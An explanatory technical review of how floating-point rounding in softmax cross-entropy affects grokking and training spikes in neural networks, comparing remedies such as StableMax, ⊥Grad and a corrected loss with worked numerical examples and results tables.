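Like the exponential, $s$ is positive, increasing and equal to 1 at zero. But it grows only linearly for positive logits and approaches zero slowly for negative ones. StableMax is equivalent to ordinary softmax on compressed logits, with $\log(1+x)$ replacing a positive logit $x$ and $-\log(1-x)$ replacing a negative one.

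For the logits 9, −9 and −9, the values of $s$ are 10, 0.1 and 0.1. The correct class gets a probability of 98% and the loss is 0.02. With logits of the form $a$, $-a$, $-a$, ordinary softmax collapses in float32 when $a$ reaches about 8.7, while StableMax would not collapse until $a$ reached about 5,800.

With StableMax and no regularization, the network grokked modular arithmetic with 40% of the pairs, where ordinary softmax had made no progress on the test set in any format. It also grokked sparse parity, where it must work out whether a few particular bits of a long binary string contain an odd or even number of ones. The weights grew substantially during these runs, so grokking doesn't require the shrinking weights that previous work had often linked to it.

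Other ways of restraining the logits had mixed results. Penalizing the size of the logits led to grokking without weight decay, and so did replacing the exponential with the first three terms of its Taylor series, $1 + x + x^2/2$. Dividing the logits by 100,000 only postponed the collapse, since the logits could grow to compensate. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability slightly below 1, prevented the collapse but kept the network from generalizing fully.

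StableMax also changes the exact loss, however, so it does not isolate the effect of rounding. At logits of 9, −9 and −9, its loss is about 650,000 times that of ordinary softmax, so training would differ even in exact arithmetic. Later experiments isolate that effect better by repairing the rounding error while keeping the softmax.

### Removing the growth itself

Prieto and colleagues also tried to prevent the growth that leads to collapse. Their optimizer, ⊥Grad (pronounced "ortho-grad"), removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights:

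$$\nabla_\perp L(\theta) = \nabla L(\theta) - \frac{\theta^\top \nabla L(\theta)}{\theta^\top \theta}\,\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\perp L(\theta).$$

Suppose that a network has only two weights, 3 and 4, and that the gradient is $(-1, -1)$. Plain gradient descent would increase both weights. The fraction in the formula is $-7/25$, so the remaining gradient is

$$(-1, -1) + 0.28 \times (3, 4) = (-0.16,\ 0.12).$$

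The step now increases one weight and decreases the other, and its length is a seventh of what it was. A small enough step in this direction still lowers the loss unless the remaining gradient is zero. The weights no longer grow systematically, though they can still grow slightly, because a step at right angles to a vector makes the vector a little longer.

On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained with the gradient-descent version of ⊥Grad reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without weight decay. On addition, Prieto and colleagues compared the AdamW version of ⊥Grad with ordinary AdamW at several strengths of weight decay. Stronger weight decay shortened AdamW's delay in generalizing up to a point, but a setting of 8 kept the network from generalizing fully. ⊥Grad was faster than AdamW at its best setting, and its training and test accuracy reached 100% at almost the same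 time.

This result bears more on the delay in grokking than on rounding. Keeping the logits from becoming large prevents collapse, but large logits may also have been slowing the network's learning before any collapse. Prieto and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay similarly. Weight decay pulls the weights back along the direction in which naive loss minimization enlarges them. At first, the gain from enlarging them exceeds this pull. Once the two balance, only changes in other directions can still reduce the loss, and the network begins to generalize.

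*Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics* (2026), a follow-up on image classification with partly wrong labels, suggests that ⊥Grad matters most when data are scarce. It measured the angle between the gradient and the weights before the projection. With 500 training images, the gradient had a clear component that enlarged the weights, but with 48,000 it was already almost perpendicular to them, so ⊥Grad had little to remove. The method helped most clearly on MNIST with noisy labels. On CIFAR, it changed the course of some runs but did not stop the networks from eventually memorizing the wrong labels.

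### Larger image and text models

Prieto and colleagues designed StableMax and ⊥Grad to test their explanation, but they also tried both on more ordinary tasks. They trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on two CIFAR image collections and on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of photographs. They also trained the small GPT-2 language model for one pass through WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For text, the figure is how often the correct next token (a word or part of one) was among the model's top five predictions.

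| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 87.17% | 59.98% | 69.33% | 60.48% |
| StableMax | 87.01% | 60.63% | 65.87% | 51.85% |
| ⊥Grad | 87.22% | 62.69% | 68.95% | 59.64% |

StableMax scored 3.5 points below the baseline on ImageNet and almost 9 points below it on text. ⊥Grad was close to the baseline everywhere and beat it by nearly 3 points on CIFAR-100.

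A likely reason for StableMax's losses is the number of classes, since GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. If the correct logit is $a$ and all the others are $-a$, softmax gives the correct token a probability of 99% at $a \approx 7.7$. With StableMax, $a$ must exceed 2,000 to reach the same probability. A model on its first pass through a large text is also far from having memorized it, so there is less collapse to prevent, while the disadvantage of the flatter function remains.

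### Small changes in the code

Prieto and colleagues found that models trained with a simple rewrite of PyTorch's log-softmax, which implements the same formula without the official code for graphics chips, kept learning after the loss had reached exactly 0. These models did better on grokking tasks than those trained with the official version, although they also stopped learning eventually. The researchers attributed this to a quirk in how PyTorch computes gradients when nobody has written a formula for them by hand.

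They do not say what the quirk is, but the chain rule suggests a possibility. The rewritten version presumably begins by subtracting the largest logit from every logit, as the official one does. The correct logit then enters the calculation twice, once as itself and once as the number subtracted. In the example with 9, −9 and −9, the first route gives a gradient of 0 because of the collapse. If PyTorch also differentiates the subtraction, the second route gives minus the sum of the wrong classes' gradients, or $-3.0 \times 10^{-8}$, which is the correct answer. The official code uses a ready-made formula for the whole function, so it would miss this second contribution.

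Adam's constant $\varepsilon$ can also stop learning. In some runs, learning stopped before any collapse because the gradients had become small compared with $\varepsilon$, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ would have let it continue. With the usual $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, a gradient of size $e^{-m}$ falls to $\varepsilon$ at a margin $m$ of about 18, shortly after the float32 threshold. Running the softmax in float64 may therefore extend learning by less than the thresholds suggest.

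Rounding can affect grokking without softmax collapse. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained an 11,856-parameter transformer on addition modulo 10, using 300 random seeds. Each seed ran once on one CPU thread and once on four, which changes only the order of some additions. In 49 of the 300 pairs, one run grokked and the other did not, though the total number of runs that grokked was similar in the two settings, at 74 and 81. When Ootani compared a CPU with a GPU, the outcome differed for 19 of 100 seeds, and the totals were 86 and 85.

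Ootani contrasts this with softmax collapse, which shifts the results in one direction. The finding is also a reason for caution about any single pair of runs in different formats, since one may grok and the other fail by chance. The precision experiments are more convincing than a single pair because test accuracy stopped rising when collapse began and the formats ranked in the predicted order.

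### Other explanations of grokking

Softmax collapse is an explanation of why grokking fails, and naive loss minimization is an explanation of why it takes so long. Neither explains why a network would find a general solution at all. Several rival theories start from that question, and most give weight decay a larger role.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the network contains two mechanisms, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. The generalizing mechanism takes longer to learn but produces larger logits from weights of the same total size. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training gradually shifts weight from the memorizing mechanism to the generalizing one. The memorizing mechanism becomes less efficient with each added example, but the generalizing one does not, so there should be a critical training set size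 above which training favors generalizing.

This theory made the surprising prediction that a network that has already grokked will lose its ability to generalize if training continues on a much smaller dataset. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it "ungrokking". The softmax collapse explanation does not predict ungrokking, because collapse can stop a network from improving but would not make it return to memorizing.

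A theory that relies on weight decay has trouble explaining the StableMax networks, however, because they grokked without it. Their weights also showed a structure that some researchers had attributed to weight decay. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a grokked transformer adds modulo 113. It represents numbers as angles on a circle, so that sums wrap around as they do in modular addition, and it uses only a few of the possible frequencies. They described a late "cleanup" phase in which weight decay removes what is left of the memorized solution. Prieto and colleagues computed the Fourier components of the output weights in a network that had grokked with StableMax and no weight decay. These were also sparse, with only a few strong frequencies. The researchers call the result superficial, and it does not establish that the network uses the same algorithm, but it does suggest that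 weight decay isn't needed to produce the sparse structure.

Varma and colleagues also start from the observation that cross-entropy keeps pushing the logits up after training accuracy reaches 100%. The two views differ on whether weight decay mainly selects the better mechanism or mainly limits the growth of the logits.

Grokking can also occur without softmax. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes a model with two weights, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, trained with squared error on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Within about ten steps the weights are near 0 and 2, which fits the example but is wrong for most other sums. Weight decay then slowly moves them to 1 and 1, which is correct for all sums. Neither rounding nor large logits cause this delay.

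Another theory describes grokking as a change from lazy to rich training. The network first fits the data by adjusting its output layer while hardly changing its hidden layers (the lazy phase), then learns useful features in the hidden layers (the rich phase). *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) gives a related analysis, in which weight decay strengthens the gradient that reaches the hidden layer. In its example, a network trained on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 71 grokked with a little weight decay but not without it.

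Prieto and colleagues accept much of the lazy-to-rich account. They add that rounding can keep a network in the lazy phase, which would explain why cross-entropy usually needs regularization. Shallow networks trained with squared error can grok without it. This fits their view, because squared error penalizes logits that overshoot their targets. But they also report that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in the same settings. Softmax collapse cannot be the reason, since squared error involves no softmax.

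A later experiment supports the part of their account about large logits. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, trained small networks on modular addition and rescaled the weights after every step to keep their total size fixed. With weights 15% larger, grokking took about 3.4 times as long. Truong then kept the larger weights but divided the logits by a constant to restore their original scale before computing the loss. This removed 83% of the extra delay for one modulus and 89% for another. Large weights thus seem to delay grokking mainly because they produce large logits.

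One case in the same study suggests that collapse does not always prevent grokking. With the weights 25% larger, 31% of the training examples collapsed in float32, and the network grokked after about 25,000 steps. In float64 it had not grokked after 60,000. The rounding error seems to have brought grokking forward, though Truong regards the float32 result as spurious and leaves it out of the analysis. These runs used weight decay and a fixed weight size, unlike those of Prieto and colleagues, so they do not overturn the earlier results.

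## Slingshots: how the same error restarts learning

Softmax collapse removes the correct class's gradient but leaves small gradients for the wrong classes. If training with Adam continues long enough, these leftover gradients can push the network out of its memorized state. The loss jumps, the missing gradients return, and learning starts again.

### Spikes without an explanation

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues described the spikes in *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), before anyone had connected them with rounding. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 parameters on modular division, using Adam and no weight decay. The network fitted the training pairs by about step 300, but accuracy on the other pairs began to improve only after step 100,000.

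Between these points, the last layer repeated a cycle. Its weights grew quickly while the loss stayed close to zero. Then the loss spiked, the network got some training pairs wrong, and the weights levelled off. The outputs of the earlier layers hardly changed while the weights grew, but changed rapidly at the spike. Thilak and colleagues named this cycle the slingshot. Without weight decay, grokking occurred almost only in runs with slingshots, usually as one began.

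Thilak and colleagues found slingshots in transformers, convolutional networks, fully connected networks and even linear networks. Slingshots appeared with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp (a related adaptive method), but not with gradient descent. They suspected that as the weights grew, they reached a region where the loss surface curves so sharply that Adam overshoots. The curvature along Adam's path did peak at the spikes, but they conceded that they had no satisfactory theory.

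In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues produced slingshots in a one-layer transformer by calculating the loss with lower precision. They suggested that this rounds many gradients to zero, and that adaptive optimizers work poorly when gradients differ greatly in size. Prieto and colleagues later suggested that slingshots might prevent complete softmax collapse, which would explain how some networks grok without weight decay. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues worked out how softmax collapse could cause the loss spikes in slingshots.

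### How the drift begins and grows

The last layer has a weight vector $W_k$ for each of the $K$ classes. It takes a feature vector $h$ from the previous layer and computes the logits $z_k = W_k \cdot h$. The gradient for $W_k$ is the gradient for $z_k$ times $h$. In exact arithmetic, the logit gradients sum to zero, so the weight gradients do too. Gradient descent can therefore change individual weight vectors but not their average, $\bar W$.

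Softmax collapse breaks this balance. The computed gradients now sum to the total probability that the softmax gives to the wrong classes, which is $3.0 \times 10^{-8}$ for the logits 9, −9 and −9. Call this probability $\rho$. If all the examples in a balanced batch have collapsed and have a similar $\rho$, one step of gradient descent changes the average weight vector by

$$\Delta \bar W = -\frac{\eta\rho}{K}\,\bar h,$$

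where $\bar h$ is the average feature vector. The step pushes the wrong classes' logits down without pushing the correct one up, so on average the weights move against the features. In a network with ReLU, the features are never negative, so $\bar h$ is not zero and the drift has a consistent direction.

The drift then affects the features. Their gradient is the sum of the weight vectors, each multiplied by its logit's gradient. As long as the logit gradients sum to zero, $\bar W$ cancels out of this sum. After the collapse it contributes $\rho\bar W$, so the features move against $\bar W$. Liu and colleagues assume that the earlier layers can move the features freely, and describe the two averages by

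$$\bar W \leftarrow \bar W - \frac{\eta\rho}{K}\,\bar h, \qquad \bar h \leftarrow \bar h - \eta\rho\,\bar W.$$

Once $\bar W$ points away from $\bar h$, subtracting it makes $\bar h$ longer, and a longer $\bar h$ pushes $\bar W$ further away. In the long run, both grow by a factor of $1 + \eta\rho/\sqrt{K}$ per step and point in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues call this numerical feature inflation. In their experiments, $\bar h$ began to grow rapidly once most examples had collapsed, and the cosine similarity between the two averages approached −1.

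The formula also suggests why ordinary gradient descent does not produce slingshots. With ten classes, a learning rate of 0.001 and $\rho = 6 \times 10^{-8}$ (the value at the float32 threshold), the averages would take about 37 billion steps to double. When the gradients are far below $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, Adam behaves almost like gradient descent with a learning rate of $0.001/10^{-8} = 10^5$, so doubling takes about 370 steps.

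### What brings the gradient back

The growth adds the same large negative number, $\bar W \cdot \bar h$, to every logit, so even the correct class's logit falls far below zero. This shift doesn't change the probabilities or the margins, so the growth does not cause a spike by itself.

According to Liu and colleagues, the margins shrink because examples drift at different speeds. An example near the boundary between two classes has a larger $\rho$, so its features move faster. Eventually, examples within a class differ from one another about as much as the classes do. An update can then push the class averages further apart while moving an outlier closer to the boundary. When the outlier's margin falls below the precision threshold, its correct-class gradient returns.

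The claim that some margins must shrink is the least rigorous step in the account, because Liu and colleagues argue for it only in words. They derive the exponential growth mathematically, under idealized assumptions about how the features are arranged.

In October 2026, Barron and colleagues gave a simpler account that does not require exponential growth, in which either weight decay or the leftover updates from the wrong classes pull a few examples back below the threshold. Liu and colleagues trained without weight decay, so it cannot explain the spikes they studied. The leftover updates could explain those spikes, and the feedback loop is a more detailed proposal for how. But many of the runs that Barron and colleagues studied used strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights and therefore the logits as soon as the gradients become negligible, so a feedback loop may not be needed to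 explain those runs.

Weight decay can cause slingshots without any rounding error. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the slingshot helps with learning*, describes small networks trained on sparse parity with hinge loss. Unlike cross-entropy, hinge loss and its gradient are exactly zero once every example clears a fixed margin. AdamW's weight decay then shrinks the weights until an example falls short of the margin. The gradient returns and triggers one of Adam's oversized steps, about 3.2 times the learning rate.

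The same post reports no slingshots without weight decay, unlike Thilak and colleagues. This may be because its networks had only one hidden layer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption that features move freely is less realistic in shallow networks. Weight decay may therefore be enough to cause the spikes in a shallow network, while the feedback loop may be important in deeper networks trained without weight decay.

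### The size of Adam's step

Both accounts agree that the returning gradient causes a spike because Adam's denominator has shrunk during the quiet period. Liu and colleagues estimate the size of the resulting step for a single weight, with $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$. Before the spike, the average gradient is about $3 \times 10^{-9}$. The returning gradient is at least $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$ by their version of the threshold. Adam's two averages become

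$$m = 0.9 \times 3 \times 10^{-9} + 0.1 \times 1.19 \times 10^{-7} \approx 1.46 \times 10^{-8},$$

$$\sqrt{v} = \sqrt{0.95 \times (3 \times 10^{-9})^2 + 0.05 \times (1.19 \times 10^{-7})^2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-8},$$

and the step is

$$0.001 \times \frac{1.46 \times 10^{-8}}{2.7 \times 10^{-8} + 10^{-8}} \approx 4 \times 10^{-4}.$$

(The paper prints $\varepsilon$ inside the square root, which would give a step of only $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. The stated result follows from the usual form of Adam.)

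The measurements fit this estimate well. Before the spike, the last layer's weights changed by about $10^{-5}$ per step. At the spike, the changes clustered tightly around $\pm 4 \times 10^{-4}$, about 40 times as large. Liu and colleagues put the typical increase at about 50 times. The same calculation gives a step of about $10^{-3}$ for $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for $\beta_2 = 0.9$, and they report that the observed spikes matched both.

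However, the estimate does not explain the 40-fold increase, because a steady gradient of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ would have produced steps of $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$ even before the increase. The earlier steps of $10^{-5}$ fit a gradient of about $10^{-10}$, so a typical weight probably had a much smaller gradient than the average used in the calculation.

A step of $4 \times 10^{-4}$ is less than half the learning rate, and Adam routinely takes steps of that size early in training. Such a step probably does so much damage late in training partly because the features are inflated. A change in the last layer's weights affects the logits in proportion to the size of the features, and nearly all the weights move at once. The network's predictions become almost random. The large gradients that follow restore Adam's denominator, the network fits the training data again, and the cycle can repeat.

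### Testing the feedback loop

Liu and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time to see whether the slingshots persisted:

| Change | Slingshots |
|---|---|
| Loss computed in float64, weights kept in float32 | None |
| Logit gradients forced to sum to zero | None |
| Smallest logit kept within 100 of the largest | Still present |
| Adam replaced by gradient descent at a learning rate of $10^5$ | One spike, then permanent divergence |
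| Adam's $\varepsilon$ raised to $10^{-6}$ | Fewer |
| Adam's $\varepsilon$ raised to $10^{-5}$ | None |
| Layer normalization just before the last layer | Earlier |
| Batch normalization just before the last layer | None |

The float64 result shows that the error arises in the loss calculation, not elsewhere in the network. The spikes continued even when the logits were kept within 100 of each other, which prevents the exponentials from underflowing to zero. Underflow therefore cannot be the cause, which leaves absorption as the explanation.

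To force the gradients to sum to zero, Liu and colleagues subtracted their average from each one. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, this turns the gradients 0, $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ into $-1.0 \times 10^{-8}$, $0.5 \times 10^{-8}$ and $0.5 \times 10^{-8}$. The correct class gets back only a third of its true gradient. Barron and colleagues point out that with $K$ classes it gets back $1/K$. The method therefore restores the gradient poorly, but it helps identify what causes the slingshots. They disappeared even though most of the correct class's gradient was still missing, which suggests that the imbalance between the classes' gradients drives them.

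Liu and colleagues also switched from Adam to gradient descent immediately after the loss reached exactly zero, with a learning rate of $10^5$ to imitate Adam's largest effective learning rate. A spike followed at about the same point as in the run that kept using Adam, so triggering one does not require an adaptive optimizer. But gradient descent kept taking enormous steps after the gradients returned and never fitted the data again, so an adaptive optimizer is necessary for recovery.

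The two kinds of normalization differ in whether they remove $\bar h$. Batch normalization subtracts each feature's average over the batch, which eliminates $\bar h$ and interrupts the loop. The network then stayed at zero loss with its examples collapsed, and no spike followed. This is some of the best evidence for the loop, because it shows that collapse alone is not enough to cause a spike. Layer normalization rescales each example separately, so the examples can still share a common direction. Thilak and colleagues had seen slingshots despite batch normalization, but they had applied it inside the convolutional layers, where a later ReLU makes the average positive again.

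Liu and colleagues also tested whether slingshots occur reliably. On CIFAR-10, they trained four networks with five random seeds each: a fully connected network, a small vision transformer, and the convolutional network VGG11 with and without batch normalization in its convolutional layers. All 20 runs had slingshots. When each step used the whole training set, spikes appeared with anything from 200 images to the full 50,000.

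ResNet18 was the exception. Its wrong-class probability $\rho$ kept falling quickly, whereas in the other networks it fell slowly or levelled off before a spike. The growth is exponential only if $\rho$ stays roughly constant. For example, if $\rho$ falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, the averages grow only as a power of $t$. This explanation fits the theory, but Liu and colleagues offered it after seeing the result. A stronger test would slow the fall of $\rho$ in ResNet18 and check whether slingshots appear.

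Slingshots were more common at smaller learning rates, even though the formula predicts slower growth at those rates. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger steps keep the network away from sharp minima of the loss, but they do not test this.

### Separating rounding from curvature

The original explanation, that the loss surface becomes too sharply curved, applies to some other training spikes. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, and networks often approach this limit during training, a state known as the edge of stability. The loss then oscillates even in exact arithmetic.

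Liu and colleagues found both kinds of instability in one network whose hidden layers were only 20 values wide. Its loss spiked both early and late in training in float32, but only early in float64. They also proved that with cross-entropy the curvature approaches zero as the predictions approach certainty, provided the network's derivatives stay bounded. The peaks in curvature that Thilak and colleagues measured may therefore result from the returning loss rather than cause it.

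Label smoothing gives similar evidence. It prevents softmax collapse, and it removed the slingshots. But it also keeps the curvature from vanishing, and spikes of the other kind appeared.

Slingshots are rare in ordinary training, partly because weight decay limits the logits. Small batches also help, since examples seldom all collapse at once. When Liu and colleagues trained VGG11 on batches of 256 images, about half of the examples had collapsed after a million steps, but no spike occurred because the other examples still supplied correct-class gradients, which kept Adam's denominator from shrinking. The collapsed half still caused the drift, and $\bar h$ and the logits grew rapidly late in training, so the rounding error can be present even when the loss curve is smooth. Subtracting $\bar W$ from the weights considerably slowed the growth in $\bar h$ and the logits.

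### Use of the error or a lucky disturbance

In runs on division modulo 97, test accuracy stepped up with each slingshot and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. (The paper's settings list 100,000 steps, so the longer figure may come from an extended run.) Liu and colleagues interpret the spikes as repeated disturbances that move the network to a different region of the loss surface, from which it may find a more general solution.

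Slingshots use numerical error in a weaker sense than the networks of Foerster and Murphy do. Their training methods adjusted the weights to make use of underflow or rounding because this improved the score. Adam does not favour slingshots in this way, since each one raises the loss that Adam is meant to reduce. The finished network also does not need the rounding error to give its answers.

*the slingshot helps with learning* tests whether slingshots push the weights in a particularly useful direction, using 100 sparse-parity runs trained with cross-entropy. The median change in the logarithm of the test loss was −0.44 over intervals with a slingshot and −0.04 over equally long intervals without one. Random jumps of the same size, starting from the same points, gave −0.37. The improvement with slingshots was statistically different from that of ordinary training, but not from that of random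 jumps. Most of the benefit may therefore come from moving the weights far enough, in almost any direction.

It is also uncertain how much of the grokking the slingshots cause. Thilak and colleagues found that raising Adam's $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-5}$ eliminated the slingshots, and that the network had still not generalized after 500,000 steps. But a larger $\varepsilon$ also shrinks Adam's steps when gradients are small, so it could have prevented grokking even if the slingshots had no effect on generalization.

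Networks can generalize without slingshots. Many of the one-layer transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay grokked without them. Thilak and colleagues reached similar accuracy on modular division without clear slingshots, either by adding weight decay, which was much faster, or by fixing the lengths of the last layer's weights and features. Barron and colleagues found tasks on which a slingshot lowered test accuracy. The current evidence therefore fits the description of a slingshot as a lucky disturbance better than the claim that networks use it, although a long run can contain many slingshots and so many chances for one to help.

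## Grokking when the softmax error is removed

Most remedies for softmax collapse change more than the rounding. StableMax replaces the loss function, ⊥Grad changes the optimizer, and zero-sum projection (subtracting the average from the logit gradients) leaves most of the correct class's gradient missing. Float64 only moves the threshold at which collapse begins. In October 2026, Barron and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a version of cross-entropy that equals the standard one in exact arithmetic but keeps the small terms that the standard one loses. Any difference between runs with the two versions must therefore come from rounding or chance.

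### Two forms of one gradient

The correct class's gradient has two algebraically equal forms:

$$\text{standard:}\quad \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} - 1, \qquad\qquad \text{corrected:}\quad \frac{-e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}},$$

where $m$ is the logit margin. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, $e^{-m}$ is $3.0 \times 10^{-8}$, and in float32 the denominator rounds to 1 in both forms. The standard form then gives $1 - 1 = 0$. The corrected form gives $-3.0 \times 10^{-8}$, because the small number also appears in the numerator, where it isn't added to anything larger.

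The standard form becomes inaccurate before the threshold. At a margin of 15, the exact gradient is $-3.06 \times 10^{-7}$. Float32 rounds the denominator to $1 + 3 \times 2^{-23}$, so the standard form returns $-3.58 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 17% too large. The corrected form stays accurate until $e^{-m}$ underflows, at a margin of about 88.

The loss needs a similar repair. The corrected program leaves the correct class out of the sum of exponentials and computes

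$$s = \sum_{j \ne t} e^{z_j - z_t} = e^{-m}, \qquad L = \mathrm{log1p}(s).$$

The library function log1p returns $\log(1+s)$ without first adding $s$ to 1. For small $s$ the result is almost $s$, so the loss in the example is $3.0 \times 10^{-8}$ instead of 0. Backpropagation through this formula also produces the corrected gradient. The derivative of log1p is $1/(1+s)$ and the derivative of $s$ with respect to $z_t$ is $-s$, so the gradient with respect to $z_t$ is $-s/(1+s)$. The wrong classes' gradients add up to $+s/(1+s)$, so the gradients of all the classes again sum to zero.

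The first published code contained a similar mistake. It took the logarithm of $s$ and then applied softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$, which also equals $\log(1+s)$ in exact arithmetic. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Maaz, 2026) tested this code on thousands of random inputs, checking for each that the softmax gradients summed to zero. The code failed on logits as extreme as $10^{308}$ and $-10^{308}$. Their difference overflows, so $s$ is 0, and backpropagation through $\log 0$ produces NaN.

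Such logits are unrealistic, but Maaz points out that transformers create the same situation by design. They also use softmax to compute how strongly each token attends to the others, and a mask gives later tokens a score of $-\infty$. The first token can attend only to itself, so every other exponential is 0. Applying log1p directly to $s$ avoids the problem, because its derivative at 0 is 1. Barron and colleagues corrected their code and traced the mistake to an agent that had simplified the code for publication. The code used in their experiments did not contain the mistake.

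They also fixed a related error in distillation, where a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities. The gradient is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's. Standard programs calculate the two in slightly different ways, so the difference may not be zero even when the logits are identical. To test this, they gave a student the exact weights of a teacher that could already add modulo 53, so it had nothing left to learn. With the standard loss in bfloat16, Adam amplified the rounding error, and the student drifted away from the teacher and lost accuracy. When they computed the gradient from the differences between the logits, the student did not drift in any format.

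### Where the margin comes to rest

With the corrected loss, softmax collapse no longer limits the margin. Under AdamW with weight decay, something else does. When the gradient $g$ of a weight $\theta$ is steady, Adam's two averages settle at $g$ and $g^2$, and the weight stops changing when

$$\frac{g}{|g|+\varepsilon} + \lambda\theta = 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad |g| = \varepsilon\,\frac{\lambda|\theta|}{1-\lambda|\theta|}.$$

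The learning rate and the two decay rates, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, drop out. A weight of 0.1 with $\lambda = 1$, for example, comes to rest when its gradient has fallen to about $0.11\,\varepsilon$. Since the gradients of a network that has memorized its data shrink in proportion to $e^{-m}$, the resting margin is

$$m^\star \approx \log(1/\varepsilon).$$

Adam takes steps of nearly full size while the gradient is well above $\varepsilon$, so the margin keeps growing. Below $\varepsilon$ the steps shrink with the gradient, and weight decay soon balances them. The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the sizes of the weights and how the gradient spreads over them. Measurements show that this constant is small, though the derivation doesn't. For $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-16}$, the formula gives margins of 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8, and the measured margins were 17.9,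 27.4 and 36.8.

With the default $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, the resting margin of 18.4 is just above float32's threshold of 16.6, so a network trained with the standard loss reaches the threshold shortly before its margin would have come to rest. This happens whenever $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $2^{-p}$, which is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in float32. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, the margin would rest at 16.1, and Barron and colleagues report that the standard loss then settles without spikes. The slingshots in these runs therefore occur partly because the optimizer's default $\varepsilon$ happens to be smaller than float32's $2^{-p}$.

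Liu and colleagues argue that slingshots are rare in practice partly because weight decay keeps the logits too small for collapse. The formula also qualifies this explanation, because the strength of weight decay affects the resting margin only through a logarithm. If the weights stayed the same size, making weight decay ten times as strong would lower the margin by only about 2.3. On a task that a network can memorize completely, even strong weight decay may leave the margin above the threshold.

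Barron and colleagues wanted to test the formula down to $\varepsilon = 0$, but Adam squares the gradients, and in float32 the squares underflow at a margin of about 38. They therefore used LaProp, a variant of Adam, and tracked the gradients' sizes without squaring them. With weight decay, the margin levelled off near $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for every nonzero $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, it rose to about 81, where the gradients themselves underflowed. Without weight decay, the margins rose past $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ because nothing balanced Adam's remaining steps.

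### The remedies compared

The main comparison used a one-layer transformer without layer normalization, trained on half of the addition table modulo 31. Each run lasted 10,000 full-batch steps of AdamW with $\lambda = 1$. The results table lists the format of the logits when they enter the loss. Accuracies are percentages on the test pairs, with the spread over three to five random seeds. The last column gives the final margins in the same order of $\varepsilon$.

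| Loss | Format | $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ | $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$ | $\varepsilon = 10^{-16}$ | Final margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | bfloat16 | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 99.8 ± 0.2 | 98.9 ± 2.4 | 17.9; 27.4; 36.8 |
| Corrected | float32 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.6 ± 0.7 | 99.0 ± 2.3 | 17.9; 27.4; 36.8 |
| Corrected | float64 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 1.1 | 99.0 ± 2.0 | 17.9; 27.4; 36.8 |
| Standard | bfloat16 | 93.3 ± 7.4 | 94.9 ± 4.9 | 94.2 ± 8.3 | 5.1; 5.6; 5.8 |
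| Standard | float32 | 94.3 ± 5.4 | 96.4 ± 5.1 | 96.5 ± 4.3 | 13.0; 15.1; 12.7 |
| Standard | float64 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 97.2 ± 3.2 | 17.9; 27.4; 30.1 |
| Zero-sum projection | float32 | 97.9 ± 3.2 | 48.9 ± 2.6 | 49.3 ± 2.5 | 17.0; 18.9; 18.9 |
| StableMax | float32 | 97.3 ± 4.7 | 95.6 ± 2.0 | 97.3 ± 4.3 | 3,200; 5,661; 6,313 |
| StableMax | float64 | 97.4 ± 4.2 | 96.7 ± 5.3 | 95.6 ± 2.7 | 3,170; 21,252; 2,322 |

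The clearest result is that the corrected loss gives the same margins in all three formats, even though bfloat16 has only 8 binary digits of precision. With the standard loss, the margins depend on the format, staying near 5.5 in bfloat16 and ending below 16.6 in float32. In float64, they match those from the corrected loss until $\varepsilon = 10^{-16}$, where the resting margin of 36.8 slightly exceeds the float64 threshold of 36.7.

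The differences in accuracy are smaller and less certain. The standard loss was less accurate than the corrected loss in all six comparisons in bfloat16 and float32, but only by three to seven points, and the spreads often overlapped. Even in bfloat16, where collapse begins earliest, accuracy was above 93%. Softmax collapse therefore doesn't prevent grokking when weight decay is strong enough to keep restoring the lost gradients.

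Zero-sum projection worked fairly well at the default $\varepsilon$, where the network is only slightly past the threshold. At smaller values of $\varepsilon$, the margin stalled near 19 and test accuracy fell below 50%. With 31 classes, the projection restores only 1/31 of the correct class's gradient.

StableMax scored two to four points lower than the corrected loss in float32. Float64 didn't consistently help it, so the shortfall probably comes from the function's different shape rather than from rounding. The comparison is somewhat unfair to StableMax, which Prieto and colleagues designed to show that networks can grok without weight decay.

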